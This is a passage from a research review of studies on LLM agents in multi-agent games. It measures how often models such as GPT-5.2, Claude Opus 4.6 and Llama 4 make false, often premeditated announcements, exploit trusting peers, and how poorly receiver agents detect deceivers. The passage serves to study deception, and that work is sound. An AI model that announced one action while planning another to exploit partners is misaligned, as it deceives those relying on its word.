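Wang's results suggest that a receiver could ask its partner to state, in a fixed format, what it will do and what would make it stop cooperating, instead of asking for an explanation. The receiver would then misread its partner less often. Wang's agents almost always acted on the decisions they stated in this way, but their opponents could not read those statements, so the agents had nothing to gain by stating a false decision.

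## How often agents announce one action and take another

When other agents read an announcement before they act, the sender may gain by announcing something false. Researchers can measure how often agents announce one action and take another. If they also collect each agent's private plan before the announcement, they can check whether the agent already intended to act differently.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected plans, announcements and actions from agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played a game together for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent privately wrote down the action it intended to take, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others. The agents then announced their actions one at a time, and each could read the earlier announcements. All five then chose their real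 actions without seeing one another's choices. After learning everyone's action and payoff, each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short assessment. The prompt for the next round included these assessments.

The announcements were non-binding and had no direct effect on payoffs. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own outcome, but no instruction to make or avoid false announcements. The six games differ in what an agent can gain by misleading the others.

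| Game | Choice | Payoff to each of the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | 5 for a cheap dish or 10 for an expensive one, minus a fifth of the total bill (2 per cheap dish, 8 per expensive one) |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | 0 at home; at the bar, 10 if at most two agents go and −5 otherwise |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteers; for the rest, 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
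| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Own catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds 15 |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus a fifth of 1.5 times all contributions |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times own effort |

Each model played every game with copies of itself, which makes 18 conditions. In another 108 conditions, one or two agents of one model played among agents of another. With 20 repetitions of each condition, the agents made about 126,000 decisions.

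### Classifying a round

The commitment-breaking rate is the share of announcements that agents did not carry out. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan:

Premeditation rate = N(action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / N(action ≠ announcement),

where N counts decisions. In this invented round of the Diner's Dilemma, the agents behave in five different ways.

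| Agent | Private plan | Announcement | Order | Classification | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Fully honest | 0.6 |
| B | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Broken, premeditated | 5.6 |
| C | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Broken, impulsive | 5.6 |
| D | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Kept, although the plan differed | 0.6 |
| E | Cheap | Expensive | Cheap | Broken, premeditated | 0.6 |

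Agents B, C and E broke their announcements, so the commitment-breaking rate is 60%. Of these three, B and E had announced a different dish from the one they planned to order, so the premeditation rate is 67%. Agent E counts as a premeditated deceiver even though it ordered the cheap dish and helped to pay for B's and C's expensive ones. An agent that planned, announced and ordered the expensive dish would count as fully honest, even though its order would cost every other diner 1.2 more than a cheap one.

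These labels can also misclassify a change of mind as deception. Agents announce in turn, so one that announces something different from its plan may have revised the plan after hearing the others. The labels are also ambiguous in the games with six possible actions. Shi and colleagues write that they don't count a broken announcement as premeditated if the final action matches neither the announcement nor the plan, but their formula lacks this condition. If an agent planned to catch five fish, announced two and caught three, the formula would count the broken announcement as premeditated, contrary to their description.

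### Differences between games

In groups where all agents used the same model, agents broke about 49% of their announced commitments on average, and about 79% of those breaks were premeditated. Both figures varied widely between games. The table gives the commitment-breaking rate, with the premeditation rate in brackets, calculated from the paper's breakdown of decisions.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
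|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (no breaks) | 25.0% (75%) |

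No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 did what it announced all 1,000 times in Weakest Link, but did something else most of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A peer that had learned to trust Claude in Weakest Link would have been wrong to trust it as much in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

Incentives explain part of the pattern. In Weakest Link, an agent that intends to make little effort gains nothing when the others make more, so it has no reason to exaggerate. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that intends to order the expensive dish gains 1.2 for every other diner it persuades to order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements least in Weakest Link and most in the Diner's Dilemma, as Farrell and Rabin's self-signaling test predicts. Incentives do not explain Llama's false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where it said it would order the expensive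 dish and then ordered the cheap one.

Premeditation matters to a peer because it means the sender's private plan was more accurate than its announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's orders matched its private plans in 99.9% of decisions and its announcements in 3.3%, so a partner that could read the plans would have known almost exactly what to expect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements in 71% of decisions and its plans in 54%. Agents there often changed their minds after writing a plan, so reading the plans would have helped less.

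Shi and colleagues caution that the private plan is generated text and may not faithfully reflect the agent's reasoning, so they call the measure self-reported premeditation. The prompts may also encourage agents to plan to announce one action and take another, because they ask for the intended action and the announcement separately.

### Breaking an announcement by cooperating

Llama and GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about equally often in the Diner's Dilemma, but the Llama agents earned an average of 2.99 per round and the GPT agents 2.00. Each expensive dish gives one diner 5 more in enjoyment but adds 6 to the bill, so it lowers the group's total payoff by 1. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The averages therefore mean that Llama agents ordered the cheap dish about 99% of the time, while GPT agents always ordered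 the expensive one.

GPT agents usually announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, as an exploiter would. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then cooperated by ordering the cheap one. An agent that believed a Llama agent's announcement would have expected to lose by cooperating, even though the Llama agent was about to cooperate. Shi and colleagues do not establish why the Llama agents behaved this way.

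Llama agents did not seem to recognise how well they were doing together. They gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, slightly below the 1.17 that GPT agents gave one another. The instructions may have contributed to the low scores, because they defined a score of 1 as "will definitely defect/lie". Llama's partners lied in almost every round but almost never defected, and the scale has no separate score for an agent that lies but cooperates.

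In the El Farol Bar, Llama's false announcements benefited nobody. In nearly every round, its agents announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, earning 0.01 on average. Two of them could have gone each time and earned 10 apiece. Perhaps each agent made the announcement to keep the others away, or stayed home because it expected the bar to be full, but the payoffs fit either explanation.

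### Changes over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in how often agents broke their announcements over time. Some agents had a high rate throughout, such as GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma (90% to 100% in every round) and Llama in Public Goods (83% to 91%). In other cases the rate dropped almost at once. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Some rates fell more slowly. Claude's fell from 95% to 41% in the Tragedy of the Commons, for example. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% at first to about a third from the fourth round on.

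Llama in the Volunteer's Dilemma fits none of these patterns. It broke 98% of its announcements in the first round and 41% in the second, and the rate then rose to 70% by the tenth.

More honest announcements did not necessarily bring more cooperation. Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned 2.00 in almost every round, which means they kept ordering the expensive dish and only stopped announcing the cheap one. The same difference between honesty and cooperation appears in Public Goods, where we can calculate the average contribution from the average payoff, which is 5 plus half that contribution.

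| Model in Public Goods | Announcements broken, first and last round | Average contribution out of 5, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, then 5% | 0.2, then 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, then 8% | 0, then 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89%, then 90% | 2.0, then 0.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both became honest, but the GPT agents truthfully announced that they would give almost nothing, while the Claude agents began to contribute. To tell which model was cooperating in the last rounds, a peer would have had to read what the agents announced as well as know how often they kept their word.

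### When different models play together

The 108 mixed conditions test whether one model can rely on another's announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62. These gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. When the Llama agent announced last, after reading everyone else's announcement, the gap widened from 1.55 to 2.45 with GPT-5.2 and from 2.60 to 2.77 with Claude.

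Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats an announcement of the cheap dish as a commitment and responds by ordering the cheap dish itself, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat the announcement as non-binding and order the expensive dish regardless.

The results with GPT-5.2 support this explanation. All diners at a table pay the same share of the bill, so a payoff gap of 1.55 means that the Llama agent ordered the expensive dish 31 percentage points less often than its partners. Together with the average payoffs, this implies that the GPT agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so they must have falsely announced the cheap dish about that often. The Llama agent's orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, compared with about 39% if it had ignored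 them.

False promises can't account for most of what the Llama agent lost with Claude agents. The Claude agents also ordered the expensive dish almost every time, but they usually said they would, and they broke only 14% of their announcements. The Llama agent still ordered the cheap dish about half the time and lost more than it had with GPT-5.2. Its trust in the Claude agents even rose, from an average score of 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five.

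One GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents produced no gap. All five ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. By the second half of the game, the GPT agent gave its partners an average trust score of 3.6 and they gave it 4.1, although none of them was cooperating. Agents that rate each other this way mostly record whether announcements came true, so an honest defector can get a higher trust score than a cooperator whose announcements are false.

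Two further results make the general explanation less certain. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed and the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the others. In several other games, the two models' deception rates nearly swapped when the minority grew from one agent to two. In the El Farol Bar, for example, one GPT agent broke 44% of its announcements and its four Llama partners broke 98%, but with two GPT agents, GPT broke 93% and Llama broke 43%. A second minority agent may change how both models behave, or some rows of the results may have the models' labels swapped.

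Payoff gaps can also arise without exploitation. The largest gaps in Shi and colleagues' full results are in the El Farol Bar game, though they describe the gaps there as minimal. A Claude agent announcing last among four Llama agents earned 8.55 per round, 8.51 more than its partners. It could go to an empty bar because the Llama agents usually stayed home. They earned close to 0, as they had in all-Llama groups, so Claude's gain took almost nothing from them.

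### What other studies count as a lie

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the companion study by the same group, reports similar rates, but they measure a different decision. The researchers assigned an announcement to one agent, told it what the others had announced, and asked it to act once. They tested every possible combination of announcements in the same six games, with groups of three to five agents. The rates averaged 56.6% across the nine models, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

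An agent in this design can break its announcements at a high rate just by ignoring them. Suppose every possible announcement is assigned equally often. An agent that ignores its announcements will break half of them in the three games with two actions and five-sixths in the three games with six actions. That averages 66.7%, the same rate that Shi and colleagues report for GPT-5-mini at every group size. The match could be a coincidence, but an agent can reach that rate without trying to mislead.

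The companion study also sorts broken announcements by who would benefit if everyone else kept their word, a distinction lost in a single lying rate. When breaking an announcement would benefit the agent without harming the group, models broke it 72.9% of the time on average. When it would benefit the agent at the group's expense, they did so 38.4% of the time. When it would help the group without benefiting the agent, for example by catching fewer fish than announced to save the lake, they did so 27.7% of the time.

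*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares the attacks agents declare with the ones they carry out. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini managed resources, built up military forces and could attack their neighbours in a network. Before each turn, an agent could declare whom it would attack next, or that it would attack nobody. If its next move did not match, the researchers counted the declaration as a lie. The lie rate was 44% when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

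In most of these lies, agents threatened an attack and then held back, or named one target and attacked another. Permission to lie doubled the share of declarations that named the wrong target, from 17% to 34%. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only about 0.4% to 2% of all declarations, but such promises could still be unreliable if agents rarely made them. If only one declaration in ten had promised peace, for instance, a rate of 2% would mean that a fifth of those promises were false. Some of the mismatches counted as lies may also be honest changes of plan, since a target can arm itself between the declaration and the attack.

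Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoided this ambiguity by having the model choose first. Each of 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, picked one of two options, wrote a free-form message to the other player, and then left that player to choose. The prompts did not ask for deception. Human and machine raters labelled which option each message claimed the model had picked, and messages that named neither option did not count as false.

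Taylor and Bergen call a false message deceptive only if the sender could benefit from it. They compared Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins what the other loses, with a game that always paid nothing. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies, although the difference remained significant in only four after a stricter correction for multiple tests. Eleven models also misreported more often when the other player had yet to choose than when it had already chosen and the message could no longer influence it. This suggests that many of the false messages were due to an incentive rather than random error. Adding the reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight models.

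The four studies therefore count different things.

| Study | Where the announcement comes from | What counts as false | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Lie* | The agent, after a private plan | Any action other than the one announced | 0% to 98.6%, by model and game |
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | The researchers | Any action other than the one assigned | 56.6% on average |
| *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* | The agent, one turn ahead | An attack, or lack of one, that differs from the declaration | 44%, or 65% with permission to lie |
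| Taylor and Bergen | The agent, after choosing | A message that names the option not chosen | Up to about 50% in Matching Pennies |

An average of these rates would have no clear meaning because it would combine three groups that a receiver would want to respond to differently: agents that ignored an announcement they never made, agents that threatened an attack and then decided against it, and agents that misreported a choice they had already made.

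### From broken announcements to false claims of cooperation

In the stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, a receiver could rely on cooperative messages only if at most about 13% of non-cooperators sent them. The commitment-breaking rates in *When Agents Lie* cannot be compared with this threshold, although they were above 13% in 16 of the 18 single-model conditions. They include agents that announce defection and then cooperate, and they are calculated over all announcements, while the threshold concerns only the agents that do not cooperate.

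For example, suppose 5% of agents defect, the rest cooperate, and all of them announce cooperation. Only 5% of the announcements are false, but they don't help a receiver identify the defectors, because every agent sends the same message. A receiver that knows the share of cooperators in the population can still safely cooperate in a stag hunt, because 95% of its partners will too.

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Claude almost always ordered the expensive dish, which is the non-cooperative choice. Nearly every broken announcement was therefore a false claim of cooperation, so the results give a direct estimate of how often defectors make such claims. GPT-5.2 made them in about 97% of decisions and Claude in about 27%, or 19% without the first round. Both rates are above 13%, and a receiver would have found almost no cooperators in either group anyway. The same estimate can't be made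 for Llama, which had almost no defectors.

Taylor and Bergen's stag hunt is closer to the earlier example. Their 18 models claimed the cooperative option but chose the safe one in 244 of about 2,590 trials, and did the reverse in 66. We would need the total number of safe choices to calculate how often non-cooperators made false claims. The rate was about 19% if the models chose the safe option in half of the trials, and below 13% only if they chose it in more than about 73%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and this version of the game gave them little reason to mislead, since the safe option's payoff was the same whatever the partner did.

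## How well agents judge peers from what they write

A receiver benefits from a sender's text only if it interprets the text correctly and acts on it. The most direct test would use the same game and senders throughout and vary only what the receiver sees: no text, an announcement, a rationale, or the full chain of thought. If text helps receivers judge intent, those that see more of it should cooperate more with cooperators and less with exploiters. No published experiment appears to have run this test. In the closest studies, agents either judge something other than intent, such as how similar a peer is to themselves, or exchange messages with no measure of whether they trusted the right partners.

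### More trust or better judgement

Messages can raise cooperation by making receivers trust everyone more or by helping them tell cooperators from the rest. Comparing two rates separates these effects. The hit rate, h, is how often a receiver cooperates with partners that cooperate, and the false-alarm rate, f, is how often it cooperates with partners that don't.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, a receiver earns 8 + h on average with a cooperator and 7 − 7f with a non-cooperator. If half of its partners cooperate, it averages 7.5 + 0.5h − 3.5f. The table applies this formula to four invented receivers.

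| Receiver | Hits | False alarms | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays safe | 0% | 0% | 7.50 |
| Has no text to go on | 40% | 40% | 6.30 |
| Reads messages and trusts everyone more | 80% | 80% | 5.10 |
| Reads messages and tells partners apart | 80% | 10% | 7.55 |

Messages double the hit rate for both of the last two receivers, but one of them would have done better without messages. An experiment with only well-meaning partners can't distinguish the two, because neither receiver can make a false alarm.

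### Judging a peer's similarity from its reasoning

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* comes closest to testing whether agents can tell cooperative peers from exploitative ones by reading their reasoning. In it, models read another model's reasoning, rate how similar that model is to themselves, and then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma knowing only the rating. A player gets 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

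Similarity can matter in this game if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's choice, as in evidential decision theory. Suppose, as the models most often did, that the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average, while defecting earns 1 because the partner defects in either case, so cooperating earns more when s is above 50%. Under causal decision theory, this calculation is wrong because the agent's choice has no effect on the partner's, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

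The researchers first gave nine models a made-up similarity score between 0% and 100% and collected ten decisions at each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at higher scores.

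Where a score came from had little effect on the models' decisions. Some prompts described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, which gives no information about how a partner decides. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, though both sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. In the first experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned only that a score existed but was unavailable.

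In the reading part of the study, five models rated one another. Each answered 150 questions from each of four sets: a personality test, moral dilemmas, decision theory puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A judging model then saw a peer's answers, its reasoning, or both, but not the judge's own answers, and gave a similarity score from 0 to 100. The researchers also scored each pair by how often the two models' answers matched.

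Models that saw both answers and reasoning rated similarity high on every set of questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, their ratings were far above the actual rate of agreement. Models that saw only the reasoning rated similarity about as high, while models that saw only the answers consistently rated it lower, so the reasoning made peers look more alike than their answers did.

The effect on play can be calculated from the average payoffs. Each decision to cooperate takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative decisions.

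| Source of the questions | Score from matching answers | Peer's answers only | Peer's reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality test | 71% | 40% | 80% | 63% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Decision-theory puzzles | 43% | 71% | 62% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 41% | 57% | 62% |

The models almost never cooperated when scores were based on matching exam answers, but they cooperated in more than half of decisions when they rated one another after reading the reasoning behind those answers. Agreement on hard exam questions may be a poor guide to behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, so the high ratings weren't necessarily wrong for that game. Compared with showing answers alone, adding the reasoning doubled cooperation on the personality test but lowered it on the decision-theory puzzles.

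More worryingly, the ratings depended much more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. A receiver that rates nearly every peer highly has become more trusting but no better at telling peers apart.

GPT-5.4 mini could exploit this. If it defects whatever the score, as it did in the first experiment, a peer that rates it as 85% similar will expect to earn 1.7 points by cooperating but actually earn 0. If each of the five models played every model once, including a copy of itself, and all except GPT-5.4 mini always cooperated, GPT-5.4 mini would average 2.6 points per game and the others 1.6. The overall cooperation rate would be 80%, the same as the table's rate for reasoning from the personality test. This is consistent with widespread exploitation, but other combinations of choices could produce the same average.

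The danger grows when cooperation is more valuable. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, the calculation recommends cooperating whenever similarity is above 20%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated at scores that low or slightly higher, so even weak evidence of similarity could persuade them to cooperate with an exploiter.

Similar agents also don't necessarily intend to cooperate, since two agents that always defect are perfectly similar. In one response, given a similarity score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that both players would think alike and therefore both defect. An exploiter may weigh the same payoffs as a conditional cooperator, follow most of the same steps, and differ only in its conclusion. A receiver that rates the reasoning's general style could miss that difference. The models in this experiment wrote their reasoning while answering test questions,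 with no partner to influence. An exploiter that knew its reasoning would affect a similarity score could imitate the receiver's style.

### Inferring private views from public comments

An agent that sees only its peers' public remarks has to infer what they privately think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 480 workplace cases in areas such as financial compliance and hiring. Four instances of the same model judged each case separately, choosing whether to proceed, block, or defer for review. The agents had no conflicting interests, so the experiment measures how well they read peers, but not how well they detect exploiters.

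In one case, a bank must decide whether to approve a $5 million transfer that passes through several new, anonymous digital wallets. The correct decision is to defer. The comments make proceeding look acceptable without recommending it, for example by mentioning that the client has supplied all the required identity documents. After reading the comments, each agent made its own decision and estimated what the other agents privately believed. In other conditions, agents read neutral comments, an explicit statement that a majority supported the wrong action, or the ambiguous comments along with the other agents' actual private decisions.

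The table gives the share of correct decisions for three of the nine models.

| What the agent sees besides the case | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 77.0% | 72.8% |
| Neutral comments | 75.2% | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| Ambiguous comments | 61.2% | 29.2% | 59.8% |
| A stated majority for the wrong action | 65.5% | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| Ambiguous comments and private decisions | 78.2% | 77.1% | 56.1% |

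All nine models made worse decisions after reading the ambiguous comments. Neutral comments worsened Llama-3.1-8B's decisions just as much, so the hints in the ambiguous comments can't fully explain the effect on that model. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also counted collective failures, cases where at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right after reading the comments. The failure rate ranged from 9.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

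The agents' estimates of their peers' private views were wrong 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing among three options would be wrong about 67% of the time, and five of the nine models did worse than that. The results show that the models took suggestive public text as evidence of private belief, even when it was misleading. They don't show that the models misread what their peers wrote, because the benchmark supplied the comments and attributed them to the other agents, and the comments contained no information about those agents' private decisions.

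False beliefs about peers don't fully account for the bad decisions either. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged that its peers privately favoured the suggested wrong action in 66% of cases but chose that action itself in only 20%. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the action more often (59%) than it attributed that view to its peers (44%). The comments may have persuaded some agents about the case itself. Sheshanarayana and colleagues accept that their averages can't establish whether the mistaken beliefs caused the mistaken decisions.

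Disclosing the private decisions corrected many of the errors. Among agents that were right in private but wrong after the comments, between 62% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 100% (Mistral-Small-24B) returned to the right answer. The private decisions were usually correct, so an agent could recover by copying them, even without revising its beliefs about its peers. The prompt also guaranteed that these were the others' "true private decisions", whereas an agent that receives a private plan from a possible exploiter can't be sure it is genuine.

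### Finding an assigned liar

Hidden-role games test whether players can detect others who are deliberately misleading them. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue related to the word, and the group then votes on who doesn't know it. In Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players while the whole group debates whom to expel.

Detection rates in these games are hard to interpret without the chance rate, which depends on the number of players. In a five-player game of The Chameleon, a player that knows the word and votes at random among the other four will be right 25% of the time, so a detection rate of 40% would be well above chance. In a three-player game, random votes are right half the time, so the same 40% would be below chance.

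Even if agents identified the hidden player in The Chameleon far more often than chance, they might not identify exploiters as well. Players in that game know that exactly one of them is hiding something, so they only have to pick the most suspicious. A receiver in a marketplace may face no exploiters or many, and has to judge each partner separately. The chameleon also lacks information that the other players have, which may make its clue vague. An exploiter can know everything a cooperator knows and may be able to give the same explanation word for word. It might not need to lie at all until the last step, when it takes a different action. Mafia is somewhat closer, since its hidden players have opposing aims, but the rules assign those aims and require concealment. An LLM agent that decides for itself to exploit a partner may write less guardedly or state its plan openly.

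### A one-word promise and a liar in the group

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Madmoun and Lahlou had four agents play a stag hunt in which each could broadcast a single word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same game and planted liars in the group. All four agents earn 10 if everyone hunts stag. An agent that hunts hare earns 3 whatever the others do, and an agent that hunts stag while anyone hunts hare earns nothing. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the other three are at least 30% likely to all do the same. If the partners choose independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag, because 0.67³ is roughly 0.3.

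In this game, unlike in Aumann's stag hunt, a sender that plans to hunt hare gains nothing when others believe it will hunt stag, so receivers can reasonably trust the message "stag". The jump to 96.7% shows that messages can help willing partners coordinate. Because the rules give nobody a reason to exploit, the game doesn't test whether receivers can recognise exploiters.

El Mir and colleagues replaced one or two agents with a script that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare. The main groups contained Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. They played 20 games of five rounds in each condition, and every agent could see all earlier messages, actions and payoffs. The table shows how often the unscripted agents chose to hunt stag.

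| Scripted liars in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| Two | 100% | 23% | 33% |

In the first round, the agents cooperated almost every time whether or not the group contained a liar, and hits and false alarms were both close to 100%. The liar's word was the same as a cooperator's, so no reader could have used it to tell them apart. Cooperation fell in the second round because the agents had by then seen somebody hunt hare.

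After the betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to hare for the rest of the game and earned 2.42 points per round on average, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to hunt stag and earned 0.45. After four rounds of exploitation, one Qwen agent noted that a player had consistently hunted hare. But it gave more weight to the cooperative words, which it wrote "might indicate a growing trust", and hunted stag again.

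GPT-4o sometimes made the opposite mistake. In other groups, it hunted hare in the first round in 12 of 27 games, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these games, every message indicated stag, but GPT-4o's reasoning was that differences in capitalisation "could indicate uncertainty or a lack of coordination". An agent that looks for hidden meaning in short messages can reject cooperative peers over meaningless differences.

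The agents' private reasoning would have been much more useful to a peer than the broadcasts. Among 12,600 pieces of reasoning from unscripted agents, El Mir and colleagues found only 29 (0.2%) in which the agent stated one intention and then did the opposite. As in Wang's poker study, the agents had no reason to disguise their plans, because no other player could read their reasoning. The count also excludes the liars, whose actions and messages came from a fixed script.

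Unlike exploiters, these liars do not profit from deception. A scripted liar that always hunts hare earns 3 per round whatever the others believe, while agents in groups without a liar averaged 8. In another condition, the script broadcast "stag" every time but hunted hare only half the time. It earned 2.64 per round, slightly more than its partners' 2.37 but less than the 3 it would have earned by always hunting hare. The experiment therefore shows how groups respond to a saboteur or a faulty agent. An exploiter would profit from being believed, so it would have a reason to vary its messages and make them convincing.

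El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could see. When the prompt told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, the whole group hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, the whole group hunted stag in every round. The researchers conclude that agents become cautious when they reason about what unseen players might be planning.

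The prompts differed in other ways, though. The version that disclosed the restriction told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate, while the version that hid it omitted the number of players. Even when agents could see every message, group cooperation was 70% with the first kind of prompt and 100% with the second, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Either way, the agents that cooperated most had less information than those in the ordinary game, so their trust can't have come from better evidence about their partners.

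### Restraint before any message arrives

The rules of a game can also give agents a reason to betray a trusting partner. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied such a game with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, two agents running on the same model chose between attacking and doing nothing. The outcomes ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection and doing nothing as cooperation. The game ended when either agent attacked or after ten periods, a limit the agents didn't know about.

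Without messages, 52 of 80 games (65%) ended in an attack, compared with 34 of 80 (42.5%) when agents could write public messages. GPT-5 Mini accounted for half of this decline, and Sonnet never attacked in either condition. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by enabling signalling and reciprocity.

The timing of the attacks makes it unlikely that agents held back because of anything a partner had written. Agents chose an action and wrote a message at the same time, so they could read each other's messages only from the second period on. Attacks ended 52 games played without messages and 34 played with them, and all but one in each condition came in the first period. All of the decline therefore happened before any agent had read a message from its partner. Knowing that they could exchange messages, or writing a cooperative message themselves, may have made agents more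 willing to hold back.

One-sided attacks, in which an agent attacked a partner that was holding back, ended 25 games without messages and 27 with them, while mutual attacks fell from 27 games to 7. The next table converts these outcomes into hits and false alarms by counting how often agents held back in the final period of their game, grouped by what their partner did in that period.

| Condition | Held back when the partner held back (hits) | Held back when the partner attacked (false alarms) |
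|---|---|---|
| No messages | 56 of 81 (69%) | 25 of 79 (32%) |
| Messages | 92 of 119 (77%) | 27 of 41 (66%) |

With messages, the hit rate rose slightly and the false-alarm rate doubled. The wide gap between the two rates without messages arose largely because each agent played a copy of itself. Sonnet agents met other peaceful Sonnet agents, for example, while GPT-5 agents usually met attackers and attacked too. The gap doesn't reflect skill at judging partners, because those agents had no text to judge. Adding messages made agents less likely to attack overall, but those that still attacked were about twice as likely to find their partner undefended.

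The agents' private reasoning changed along with their behaviour. Chupilkin used recurring phrases to classify each entry of reasoning, and found that trust or signalling was the main theme in 14.0% of entries in games with messages and 5.1% in games without. One GPT-5 Mini agent decided to repeat its earlier message because this would "sustain reciprocity". Part of the increase may come from the length of the games. A game that stays peaceful for ten periods produces 20 entries and a game that ends in the first period produces two, so most entries come from peaceful games, which were more common with messages.

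Some attackers stated their intentions openly. About 49% of GPT-5's public messages argued that attacking was the better choice or that striking first was necessary. In one game, an agent proposed cooperation and its partner replied that attacking was always better and that it was attacking now. This reply made the exploiter easy to recognise, but the first agent could read it only after the attack had ended the game. GPT-5 agents also proposed requiring either side to announce an attack one period in advance, which could have solved this problem. However, the game could not enforce this rule, so it would help only if an agent that wanted to attack chose to follow it.

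## What words add to a record of past actions

An agent that has met its partner before can look at what the partner did as well as what it wrote. An exploiter that cooperates to look trustworthy gives up the gain from defecting in that round, but it gives up nothing by writing a false message. However, a record covers only situations that have already arisen, and two partners with the same record may plan to act differently in the next situation.

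### What a short history can separate

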